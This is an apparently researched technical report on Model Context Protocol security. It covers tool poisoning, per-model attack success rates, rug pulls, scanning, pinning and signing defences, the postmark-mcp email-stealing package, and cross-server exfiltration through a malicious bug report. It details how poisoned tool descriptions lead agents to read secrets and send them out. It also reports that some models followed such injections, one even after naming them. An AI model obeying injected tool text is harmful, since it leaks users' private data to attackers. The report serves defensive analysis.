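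Deprecation doesn't protect anyone yet. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for users of the Python SDK, calls it "advisory": the old methods still work on connections that use revision 2025-11-25 or earlier, and developers see a warning. An SDK may keep a feature even after the specification drops it. Deployers who don't want servers to use the host's model should turn sampling off now.

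Moving away from sampling also has drawbacks. A server that contacts an AI company directly has to store its own credentials, as Descope points out, and it can send a user's data to a model that the user didn't choose and the host can't see. With sampling, a careful host could at least show the user the prompt. On the other hand, the server's operator now pays for the model, and the server can no longer send messages to the user's assistant in the user's role.

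The maintainers kept elicitation, and the new pattern will probably make it more common. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says the company's stateless server couldn't easily support elicitation before. Supabase now plans to use it to have users confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. These confirmations are useful, but the server can't verify that a person answered them. They will also accustom users to forms from tool servers, which may make a malicious form easier to miss.

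## Tool descriptions that the model reads as instructions

The host's model needs a description of each tool to choose between them. In MCP, the server provides these descriptions, so its text reaches the model even when sampling is turned off.

### Text that arrives with the tool list

The reply to `tools/list` contains the tools' descriptions, usually a note on each argument, and sometimes annotations. A description is free text, and the protocol doesn't limit its length or content. Developers often build hosts from libraries called agent frameworks, such as LangChain. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven of these frameworks and found that all of them copy descriptions into the model's context unchanged.

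The model uses tool descriptions to choose which tools to call, and the argument notes to fill in each call. This text can enter the context before the developer types a request, and it usually stays there for the whole conversation, even if the model never calls the tools.

*Annotations* are short labels for a tool's behaviour. Four are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside parties. If a server leaves a hint out, the host should assume the riskier answer. In a post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that a host might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked as read-only. A server can apply that mark to a tool that deletes files, so the rule against trusting an unknown server's descriptions covers annotations too. The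 maintainers add that most hosts trust a server once it is installed. A false annotation can therefore make the host's own code skip a check without misleading the model.

### Tool poisoning

*Tool poisoning* is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata, rather than in the tool's results as with the malicious bug report. Anyone who can file an issue can write such a report, but only someone who controls the tracker's server or its software can change the description of `get_issue`. A poisoned description can affect every conversation in which the server is connected, whereas the bug report reaches the model only if the assistant fetches it.

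Descriptions are easier to review, because a person can read them before the model does. Nobody can read next week's bug reports today.

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published in April 2025 by the security company Invariant Labs. Its researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a server whose tool appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private login key and a file of server credentials and pass both in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed a shortened version that hid the key, so the user sent the key to the server without seeing it. Invariant Labs also warned that servers can alter descriptions after approval, and that one server's descriptions can change how a model uses another server's tools.

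The company showed that the attack worked in one product but reported no success rate. The first large set of rates came from MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues that used 353 tools from 45 real servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest attack success rate among the 20 models tested was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. These models are now old, and MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model produced the tool call the attacker wanted, even if no software carried it out.

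### Attack success by model

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls in 9,720 test cases, one for each combination of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. The set-ups were the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface. In each case, they connected an agent to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with a poisoned tool. They planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and recorded any contact with a web address that stood in for the attacker's.

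The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 cases that produced a verdict, or 22.9 per cent. The other cases ended in errors or used combinations that a framework didn't support. The rates varied enormously by model:

| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 10–25% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%), Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%) |
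| 25–40% | Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%), Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%) |
| Over 40% | Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

Anthropic's three newest models in the test did far better than its two older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and a much smaller Mistral model. Newer or larger models are therefore not necessarily safer. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the difference depends mostly on how much each company invests in making its models resistant.

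A low rate can also mean that a model hardly uses tools. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their figures can't rule this out. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 are the doubtful cases, because each had exactly the same rate in all nine frameworks with typical results, which would make sense if they rarely called tools there. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resists attacks is much better, since it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks, but in four of them it pointed out the prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

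When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5 per cent of the cases had the same verdict. If each case had an independent 22.9 per cent chance of success in each run, only about 65 per cent would have matched. Once an attacker finds a description that works on one combination of model and framework, it will probably keep working until one of them changes.

The scenarios are based on published techniques, so a company may have trained its model on similar attacks. They are also the same for every model. The 0.4 per cent result for Claude Fable 5 therefore shows strong resistance to known attacks, but doesn't indicate how the model would fare against an attacker who had spent a week tailoring attacks to it.

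### Attack success by framework

Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any framework that was meant to defend against poisoned descriptions, and attribute the three exceptions to side effects of design:

- **Pydantic AI (16.6 per cent)** refuses to register two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 cases before the model ran. In the remaining cases, the rate was 25 per cent, much like the others.
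- **AG2 (4.6 per cent)** rarely completed the outgoing request, even though the model still asked for it.
- **smolagents (34.4 per cent)** presents tools to the model as program code, which may bypass training based on the usual format.

The test code may have hidden some other protection of this kind. Five frameworks, including smolagents, failed or dropped a tool when both servers used the same tool name, so Shaikh and Montaruli merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version. This affected up to 14 of the 45 scenarios. Without this change, some of those frameworks might have crashed, which would at least have stopped the attack and protected the secret.

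Although the averages are similar, individual models' rates differed between set-ups. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine typical set-ups, and the median model's by 10.2. A developer who has already chosen a model may therefore still reduce the risk by switching frameworks, but would have to test the model with each framework to find out which one helps.

### What counted as a success

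Shaikh and Montaruli sort the 2,113 successes by strength of evidence:

| Evidence | Cases | Share of successes | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's address received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's address received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

The study therefore verified theft of the secret in about one case in 36. That is a minimum, because in 1,067 cases the agent called a tool from the malicious server. In the test, this tool recorded the call and returned a canned reply without contacting the attacker's address. In a real attack, the attacker would run that server and could read everything in the call. Shaikh and Montaruli don't report how many of these calls contained the secret.

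In another 290 cases, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing over the network. These cases are weaker evidence of harm because the user loses nothing until the contents leave the machine.

### Mechanisms that the scenarios only claimed

The study also gives rates by type of attack. Two of the lowest are 3.8 per cent for "dynamic registration" (adding tools at run time) and 10.0 per cent for "notification injection". A deployer might conclude that changing the tool list at run time is fairly safe.

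But the study didn't test those changes. Shaikh and Montaruli explain that the tool descriptions in four scenarios only mention dynamic registration, notifications, streaming or semantic shadowing. The malicious server sent these descriptions in an ordinary tool list, and didn't add a tool during the session or send a notification. Each rate measures how often one piece of text that mentioned the mechanism influenced the models.

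A real attacker who adds a tool at run time has no reason to mention it. The host fetches the new list, and the model reads the new description like any other. The study's figure of 27.2 per cent for ordinary poisoned descriptions, which is based on 26 scenarios, is probably a better guide to what would happen next.

The highest rate, 51.9 per cent for "parameter binding", is also based on only 208 verdicts. Poisoned annotations succeeded in 24.3 per cent of cases, so a reviewer who reads only the descriptions can miss an attack.

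### Seven AI applications compared

Frameworks are only parts of hosts, and finished products add their own dialogs and restrictions. Huang and colleagues tested seven products in November 2025 with four poisoned tools, whose descriptions were designed to make the assistant read private files, log the user's activity, display a misleading link, or download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack ran with warnings or limits.

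| Host | Model | Private files | Logging | Link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
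| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on default settings | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Huang and colleagues' table gives only weak support for their conclusion that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because the hosts ran different models. Three hosts used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three safe results and one partial one. Cursor failed every test, but it chose among several models, so the model may have caused some or all of its failures. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute most of the blocked attacks on files and scripts to refusals by the model.

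The script test is also hard to interpret. Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to, which is closer to obeying a user than to being misled by a tool description. The study reports one verdict per combination and no success rates, and the products have surely changed since.

Its observations about the interfaces are more useful. Five of the seven hosts didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partially. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument before a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long values, so an attacker could put stolen data where a hurried user wouldn't look. Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked the misleading link only because they run in a text terminal, where the link's address was visible.

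### How an evaluation can mislabel harmless behaviour

Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their earlier experiment on poisoned tool descriptions and found that most of the apparent attacks had never happened. They had tested four small open models with clean and poisoned descriptions, and had seen apparent attacks only with the poisoned ones.

The fault was in the grading program, which factored in whether the description was poisoned. If an agent used two tools to complete an authorised task, the program could label that behaviour harmless if the description was clean and a successful attack if it was poisoned, which made the comparison circular. Ahmed and Abbas regraded the runs using only what the agents had done, and found that 58 of the 70 cases labelled as attacks or attempted hijacks were ordinary completed tasks.

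The number of runs was also misleading. The models always produced the same output for the same input, so the 10,200 runs contained only 180 distinct requests, based on 15 tasks. Regrading these requests gave 89 completed tasks, three harmless failures, one attempted hijack, three real transfers of protected data, and 84 uninterpretable results. One model produced only uninterpretable output and would have looked perfectly safe if the grading had counted that as resistance.

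Ahmed and Abbas propose testing other studies by keeping the agent's behaviour fixed, changing only the record of whether there was an attack, and checking that the verdict stays the same. They didn't apply this test to MCPTox or to Shaikh and Montaruli's work.

Shaikh and Montaruli's study would mostly pass, because its verdicts depend on recorded calls and web requests. An agent is very unlikely to contact the attacker's address unless it has read that address in the poisoned text. The evidence is weaker in the 290 cases where an agent only read the planted file. Some agents might have opened it while exploring the folder for their task, and there is no way to tell without runs on clean descriptions. Excluding all 290 would lower the overall rate from 22.9 to about 20 per cent, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

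### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the behaviour as their vulnerability.

| Recipient | Subject | Ground for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Descriptions that change after approval | Protection comes from the host's review of tool calls |
| LangChain | Unverified data from servers | The library is supposed to pass on what servers send |
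| LangChain | Arguments that skip the check against the tool's schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft (AutoGen) | Tool schemas that change | The attacker must already control a server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset (Haystack) | Tool poisoning | Users should vet outside servers as they would any other service |

Taken together, the replies make the host's developer and deployer responsible. The SDK's maintainers name the host, while Microsoft and deepset leave the decision to whoever connects the server. LangChain says of its library that "this is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation", which leaves the task to the developer who builds on it. The replies are therefore more consistent than Shaikh and Montaruli suggest when they describe an accountability vacuum in which each party points to the next.

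That position is defensible for descriptions, because a library can't know which servers its users trust. It is much weaker for LangChain's second report. The library could easily check an argument against a schema, because doing so requires no judgement about language or trust.

The position also depends on developers knowing that the job is theirs. Only three of the 12 set-ups came with a security policy, and none of the three mentioned tool descriptions, though deepset agreed to make its documentation clearer.

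*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the earliest point at which someone could prevent them. For tool poisoning, it assigns the first duty to the registries and marketplaces where users find servers. A registry that rejects a poisoned server protects everyone who would have installed it from there, but many deployers bypass registries by entering a server's address or launch command directly.

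Rostamzadeh and colleagues mark 11 of 13 existing defences as covering tool poisoning, more than for any other attack on their list. A defence counts as covering an attack if its design could detect or limit that attack. The researchers did not measure detection rates, so readers can't tell from the count whether users of these defences are safe.

### The case for resistance in the model

The best argument for relying on the model is that the three newest Claude models resisted at least 98 per cent of the attacks. Switching from Amazon Nova Pro to one of them would reduce the measured risk far more than switching between typical frameworks. A resistant model may also help against malicious bug reports and web pages, which no check of the tool list would catch.

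Shaikh and Montaruli object that no AI company contractually guarantees such resistance, and that it could change with any update. Eight of the 18 model names they used can already refer to a newer version. Shaikh and Montaruli also suggest that models may become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions. Their results for Anthropic's models suggest the opposite, but those for Mistral's models are consistent with this concern.

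Hosts can also try to make a model more careful by adding a warning to its context. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested this with a malicious tool that looked like a status report. The warning required the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code wasn't readable. Each condition had 180 runs, and a breach was any outcome in which the model didn't refuse:

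| What the model's context contained | Breaches |
|---|---|
| No warning | 90.6% |
| The warning | 9.4% |
| The warning, and a false memory that the user had approved the tool | 61.7% |
| Both of these, and a note that old memories don't authorise calls | 4.4% |

The warning's content mattered, since filler text of the same length had almost no effect. But a false memory undid most of the benefit, and models differed in whether they followed the warning or the memory. Han calls such labels a soft gate that can't replace permissions or sandboxing.

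This warning would also be impractical for many servers. The issue tracker, for example, runs on another company's machines, so the assistant can't read its code, and a model that obeyed the warning would refuse every call to it.

### The case for checks in the host

Ordinary software in the host can enforce rules that don't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. If the host prevents the assistant from opening files outside the project, a poisoned description can't change that. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend this approach in their post on annotations. They write that network controls or sandboxing should guarantee that a tool can't send data out, since a server can supply false hints.

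AG2's 4.6 per cent gives some support to this view. The models still requested the harmful calls, but the framework seldom carried them out, and this held for all 18 models. However, Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether AG2 also blocked the calls that legitimate tasks require, so the low figure doesn't show that AG2 can stop harmful calls and still complete those tasks.

Hosts can also ask the user to confirm each call. This seems useful even if the dialog shows only the action and not the tool description that prompted it. A developer who sees that the assistant is about to send a private key to an unfamiliar address hardly needs to know what prompted it. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore seem too dismissive when they treat the confirmation feature in the Agno framework as irrelevant because it omits the description. Confirmation can still fail if the dialog hides long arguments or a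 busy user approves it without reading. The stateless revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends human review but doesn't require it, as was true of the last handshake revision.

According to the maintainers, many developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, while companies want richer annotations to base their policies on. One idea is to label tools that return untrusted content. After such a tool runs, the host could require approval for anything that might send data out. This would help when a server's developers label its tools honestly and correctly. This spring, the charter of the Model Context Protocol group working on annotations still listed how annotations relate to security and human approval as an open question.

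For the coding assistant, the host's limits should come first, because they reduce the harm when the model fails. A model that resists malicious instructions in tool descriptions will fail less often. Confirmations are best kept for the few calls that delete data or send it elsewhere.

### How much scanning catches

A host or registry can also search descriptions for suspicious text before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions of more than 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

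| Check | Scenarios caught | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like phrases | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Length | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The phrase search caught everything that the scanner caught. The 25 scenarios it missed either put the malicious text outside the description or worded it so that it didn't resemble a command, for instance as a statement of company policy. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote the scanner with these attacks in mind, so an attacker who could test new wording against it would probably do even better.

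The false alarms are hard to avoid because good descriptions often contain instructions. The scanner flagged nine harmless descriptions, and six of them named another tool on the same server, typically to say when to use it instead. This advice is useful to a model but has the same form as an attack.

More elaborate scanners use a language model to judge the text, and some inspect the model's internal workings. Shaikh and Montaruli cite one that does this, MindGuard, with a reported precision of 94 to 99 per cent. It needs access to those workings, which companies don't give to customers who use their models over the internet.

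The false-alarm rate matters more as the number of tools grows. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of them. Suppose a registry scans 1,000 servers with ten tools each, and 50 of the servers are malicious. If the simple scanner's rates carried over and its false alarms were independent, it would catch about 22 of the 50, miss about 28, and flag about 500 of the 950 honest servers. Only about one in 24 flagged servers would be malicious. The developer with two servers and four tools would have about a one in four chance of seeing any false alarm, and could check it by reading a few sentences.

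## Tools that change after they were approved

When a developer approves the issue tracker, they judge the tools it offers that day. The host may go on calling those tools for months, and the tracker's company can change them at any time. Programmers call this a gap between the *time of check* and the *time of use*. A program checks something, then acts on it later, assuming it hasn't changed. In most programs an attacker has only a fraction of a second to exploit the gap, but the operator of a tool server can wait as long as they like.

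Security researchers call deliberate exploitation of this gap a *rug pull*. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines it as a malicious change to an approved tool's functions, data access or permissions that doesn't trigger a new request for consent.

MCP doesn't require the user to approve a tool again after it changes. A server can announce a change, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that the announcement only means the host's copy is out of date, not that the user must approve the new version. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without approval. The charter of the Model Context Protocol security group leaves open whether a change after approval is an ordinary new version, a reason to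 ask the user for approval again, or a security event.

### Three kinds of change

The threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) lists several forms of rug pull, including swapped descriptions, redirected addresses, altered code and compromised dependencies. The main question for the host is whether the change appears in the `tools/list` reply.

| What changes | Example | Can the host detect it by comparing lists? |
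|---|---|---|
| The definition of an approved tool | `post_comment` gets a new description or argument | Yes, if it compares the whole definition |
| The set of tools | The tracker adds `delete_project` | Yes |
| The code behind an unchanged definition | `get_issue` also sends each bug report to a third party | No |

Comparing only a tool's descriptions can miss changes to the arguments it accepts. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports that version 0.4.2 of mcp-scan, a security scanner, fingerprinted only the description and so gave no warning when a tool began to accept new arguments.

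Changes to a tool's arguments can do harm even without an attacker. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of the GitHub MCP Server. If a call to create a code repository omits the privacy setting, release 1.4 makes the repository private and release 1.3 makes it public. Suppose a model reads the definition from release 1.4 and leaves the setting out. If the operator rolls the server back to 1.3 before the call arrives, the code becomes public. A call that explicitly set the repository to private had the same effect in both releases, so hosts can avoid this particular problem by filling in important settings.

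A new tool is easy to detect because its name isn't on the saved list, but its appearance doesn't always mean the server has changed. For example, `delete_project` might appear because an administrator gave the developer wider permissions.

Changes to a tool's code are the hardest to detect. The code on a remote server can change while the tool list stays the same, and the host can't see that code. With a local program such as the file server, the deployer can at least fingerprint the files to detect that they have changed.

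### How often tools change

Tools change often, and most changes are surely innocent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had more than one version. About half (51.1 per cent) had changed their description, packages or address, and 370 of them (4.2 per cent) had moved to an address on a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover. An AI application that saved the old address would be affected only when it looked the server up again. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures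 don't measure how often the tools themselves changed.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. A developer who edits a new entry on the day of publication has probably done so before most users install it, so this figure doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation is typically already out of date.

Behaviour can also change when the version number doesn't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation:

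- Three were weather tools with new data.
- One recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted steadily away from the originals.
- Three gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because the servers' developers had not fixed the version of a library they used.

None of this was evidence of malice, but it shows that a deployer who fixes a server's version number hasn't fixed its behaviour.

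### What a list's lifetime tells the host

The stateless revision changes how hosts detect new definitions. Tool lists no longer vary by connection, hosts must subscribe to receive change notices, and each list includes a lifetime and a cache scope.

The first of these rules would have forbidden a trick that the NSA describes. In a research demonstration, a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. A malicious server can ignore the rule, but the rule makes the trick easier to recognise. If a company's gateway fetches the list over two connections with the same login and the results differ, either the operator has just released an update or the server is breaking the rules.

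The lifetime, `ttlMs`, is how many milliseconds the host may treat the list as fresh. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in their release-candidate announcement that clients "know exactly how long a tools/list response is fresh". However, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the lifetime a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before the time is up.

Suppose the coding assistant fetches the tracker's tool list at 9:00, with a lifetime of one hour (3,600,000 milliseconds). At 9:10 the tracker adds `delete_project` and rewrites the description of `post_comment`. The developer works until 9:45 and comes back at 11:30.

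| Time | Host without change notices | Host subscribed to change notices |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Has the current list and treats it as fresh until 10:00 | The same |
| 9:10 | Doesn't know that anything has changed | Receives a notice and knows that the list has changed, but not how |
| 9:11, next use | Gives the model the old list | Fetches the new list and can find both changes |
| 10:00 | Knows that its copy has expired, but not whether the tools have changed | Already has the new list |
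| 11:30, next use | Fetches the new list and can find both changes | Fetches the list again because its second copy has expired |

The first host's list is out of date for 2 hours and 20 minutes, although its lifetime was one hour. This is because clients SHOULD fetch an expired list when they next need it, and SHOULD NOT use the lifetime as a timer for automatic fetches. If the fetch at 11:30 fails, the host may keep using the old list.

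The second host depends on receiving the notice. The stateless revision of the Model Context Protocol no longer lets a server resend messages that a client missed when its stream broke. If the connection drops at 9:09 and the host subscribes again at 9:12, it never gets the 9:10 notice. Hosts should therefore fetch the tool list after every reconnection.

Neither host receives any information about the tool's code. If the tracker's company also changed how `get_issue` works at 9:10, the next call runs the new code, no matter how recently the host fetched the list.

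In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced lifetimes, McCaffrey (2026) warns that a malicious server could set a very long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore it. An attacker who wanted to slip in a poisoned description would prefer a lifetime of zero, which allows the host to fetch the list every time. However, hosts can't treat zero as suspicious because it is the Python SDK's default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

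The cache scope is either `public`, which lets a gateway give the same copy to every user, or `private`, which limits a copy to one login's permissions. If the tracker's list depends on the user's permissions but the developer marks it `public` by mistake, a security reviewer could receive a copy that the gateway fetched for someone else. The reviewer would then approve a list that doesn't match what other users get.

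### Pinning and signing

*Pinning* means that the host saves each approved definition, or a fingerprint computed from it, and blocks the tool or asks the user if a later definition differs. This works without the server's cooperation. Before computing a fingerprint for a whole list, the host should sort the tools, because the protocol recommends but doesn't require that servers return them in a consistent order. If the list spans several pages, the host should fetch all of them, starting from the first, because it could otherwise end up with a mix of old and new definitions if the list changes partway through.

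Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, offers a variant that copies the definitions into the application's source code, so they change only when the application's developers accept an update in code review. Vercel states that this prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions. It blocks later changes, but a description that was already malicious when the developer copied it stays malicious.

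Pinning doesn't seem to be common. In tests dated 30 September 2026, *SchemaCaps* found that version 1.31.0 of the official TypeScript SDK used a changed definition without warning. Vercel's AI SDK did the same unless the developer had turned on a check. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't cover what happens when an approved tool changes.

Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter system called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The tool's provider gives each definition a version number and signs it with a secret key. Any change requires a new signed version. When the host receives a definition, it:

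1. checks the signature, and rejects the tool if it is invalid;
2. looks up the version that the user approved;
3. asks for approval if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number;
4. applies the deployer's policy if the version is older;
5. saves the new approval with a fingerprint of the definition.

Unlike pinning, the signature proves who made the change. An intruder who takes over the tracker's server but not its signing key can't issue a new definition. But a provider who turns malicious still has the key, so the host has to rely on the user to refuse the change.

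ETDI also gives limited protection against changed code. Its main example of a rug pull is a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the code on the server so that it searches the user's documents, while the tool's name and version stay the same. The signed definition would still be valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a fingerprint of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its underlying service accepts. This would reveal a change to the contract, but the wallpaper tool could start searching documents without changing its contract.

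ProbeID, a system by Chen and colleagues, tests a tool's behaviour directly. It records the tool's answers to a set of test calls at approval, then later repeats a secret selection of those calls and compares the answers. In an experiment with 16 tasks, the researchers secretly replaced some of the tools with altered copies. Wrong values reached the AI agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The agent's measured task success was perfect either way, so a user who checked only whether tasks were completed would not have noticed the wrong values.

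| Remedy | Changed definition | New tool | Changed code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning definitions | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it | A prompt for every edit |
| ETDI | Detects it and shows who signed it | Detects it | Misses it unless the API contract changes | Keys to manage, and both servers and hosts must adopt it |
| ProbeID | Detects it only if the answers change | Has no earlier answers to compare | Detects it if a test call gets a different answer | Up to 512 test calls per tool |

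### The cost of asking again

Pinning and ETDI both rely on someone to judge each change. *SchemaCaps* counted the re-approval requests that different rules would produce for the same set of updates to existing tools. Pinning the whole definition produced 2,004 requests. Of these, 807 concerned only a description or title, so pinning just the arguments would cut the number by 40 per cent. But it would also let any poisoned description through without re-approval.

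A looser rule requires renewed approval only if the new version of a tool accepts calls that the old one would have rejected. This rule produced 693 approval requests, about a third as many as the stricter rule, but it missed seven changes that *SchemaCaps* classifies as increasing the tool's power and 15 that *SchemaCaps* couldn't classify.

Asking for approval again when a tool changes also assumes that the host asked the first time. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 hosts, including SDKs, and found that 32 run an ordinary tool call without approval by default. Sixteen of the 32 are SDKs, and developers who build on them can add an approval step. The other 16 are finished applications, where a changed tool may well run before anyone has looked at it.

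A company can reduce the burden by having one person review changes for everyone. If 500 developers share 40 tools, and the tools change at the rate Liu and colleagues found, at least 13 tools would change between their servers' first and latest versions. Asking every developer to approve each change would take at least 6,500 prompts, while a central reviewer would make at least 13 decisions. Both numbers would be higher if some tools changed several times.

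*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry entries for 89 days and found that rechecking only the servers that have changed often in the past misses too many of the entries that need another look. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text reviewed and regularly checking every server.

### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known real case is postmark-mcp, a server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its publisher put it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, in September 2025. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed it, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own open-source server. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version that turned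 malicious. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 downloads a week.

Postmark, which had no part in the package, writes that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", but the harmless versions were current for only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The OSV entry appeared on 26 September. Most victims probably installed the package after it had turned malicious, so they experienced an impersonation of Postmark, and only the earliest users experienced a rug pull.

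Most of the proposed remedies would have failed even for those early users. The attacker changed only the code, so the tool's name, description and arguments could stay the same, and comparing tool lists would have found nothing. A confirmation dialog would have shown only the intended recipient, because the server added the hidden one afterwards. Under ETDI, the publisher could have signed the package. ProbeID wouldn't have helped either, because it can't detect leaks that leave a tool's answers unchanged, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

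Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected the early users, as long as someone read the code before upgrading. The added line was short enough to spot by comparing the two versions. Users who installed the package later needed to know that Postmark hadn't published it.

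## Several servers in one conversation

A developer can check the file server and the issue tracker separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still create a new risk by connecting both to the same assistant. The tracker brings in text written by strangers, and the file server gives the model access to private files.

The Model Context Protocol specification has included the principle that servers should not "see into" each other since its first revision in November 2024. This principle limits what the host sends to each server, but not what one server's text can lead the model to do with another server's tools.

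### How one server's text reaches another's tools

*Agents* are AI applications that call tools repeatedly until a task is done. In the common design that *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examines, the host adds each server's reply to a single context and by default treats it as trusted input. In the running example, the malicious bug report would work like this:

1. The tracker returns the report, in which a stranger asks for a copy of a private file in a comment.
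2. The model outputs a call to `read_file`. The file server gets a well-formed request from its usual host and returns the file.
3. The model outputs a call to `post_comment` containing the file's text. The tracker gets the call with the developer's valid token and publishes the comment.

Neither server had the information needed to refuse its request, because the file server never received the bug report and the tracker received nothing to show that the comment came from a private file. The model acted as a confused deputy, using the developer's access to both servers on behalf of a stranger. Keeping the servers apart protects each server's data from the other, but it also means that only the host has enough information to detect the attack.

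Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite it to explain why a tool's risk depends on what else is connected.

| Connected | Private data | Text from strangers | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server only | Yes | Only if project files contain it | No |
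| Issue tracker only | Only what the tracker holds | Yes | Yes, through comments |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A deployer can apply this test to the whole set of servers without examining every pair. The host's own tools count too, because if the assistant can already read files or fetch web pages, one added server may complete the combination.

A malicious server can put instructions about another server's tools in its own descriptions or replies, for example to add a hidden recipient to every email. *MCP-38* calls this cross-server tool shadowing. The model makes the altered call, so the malicious server never contacts the email server.

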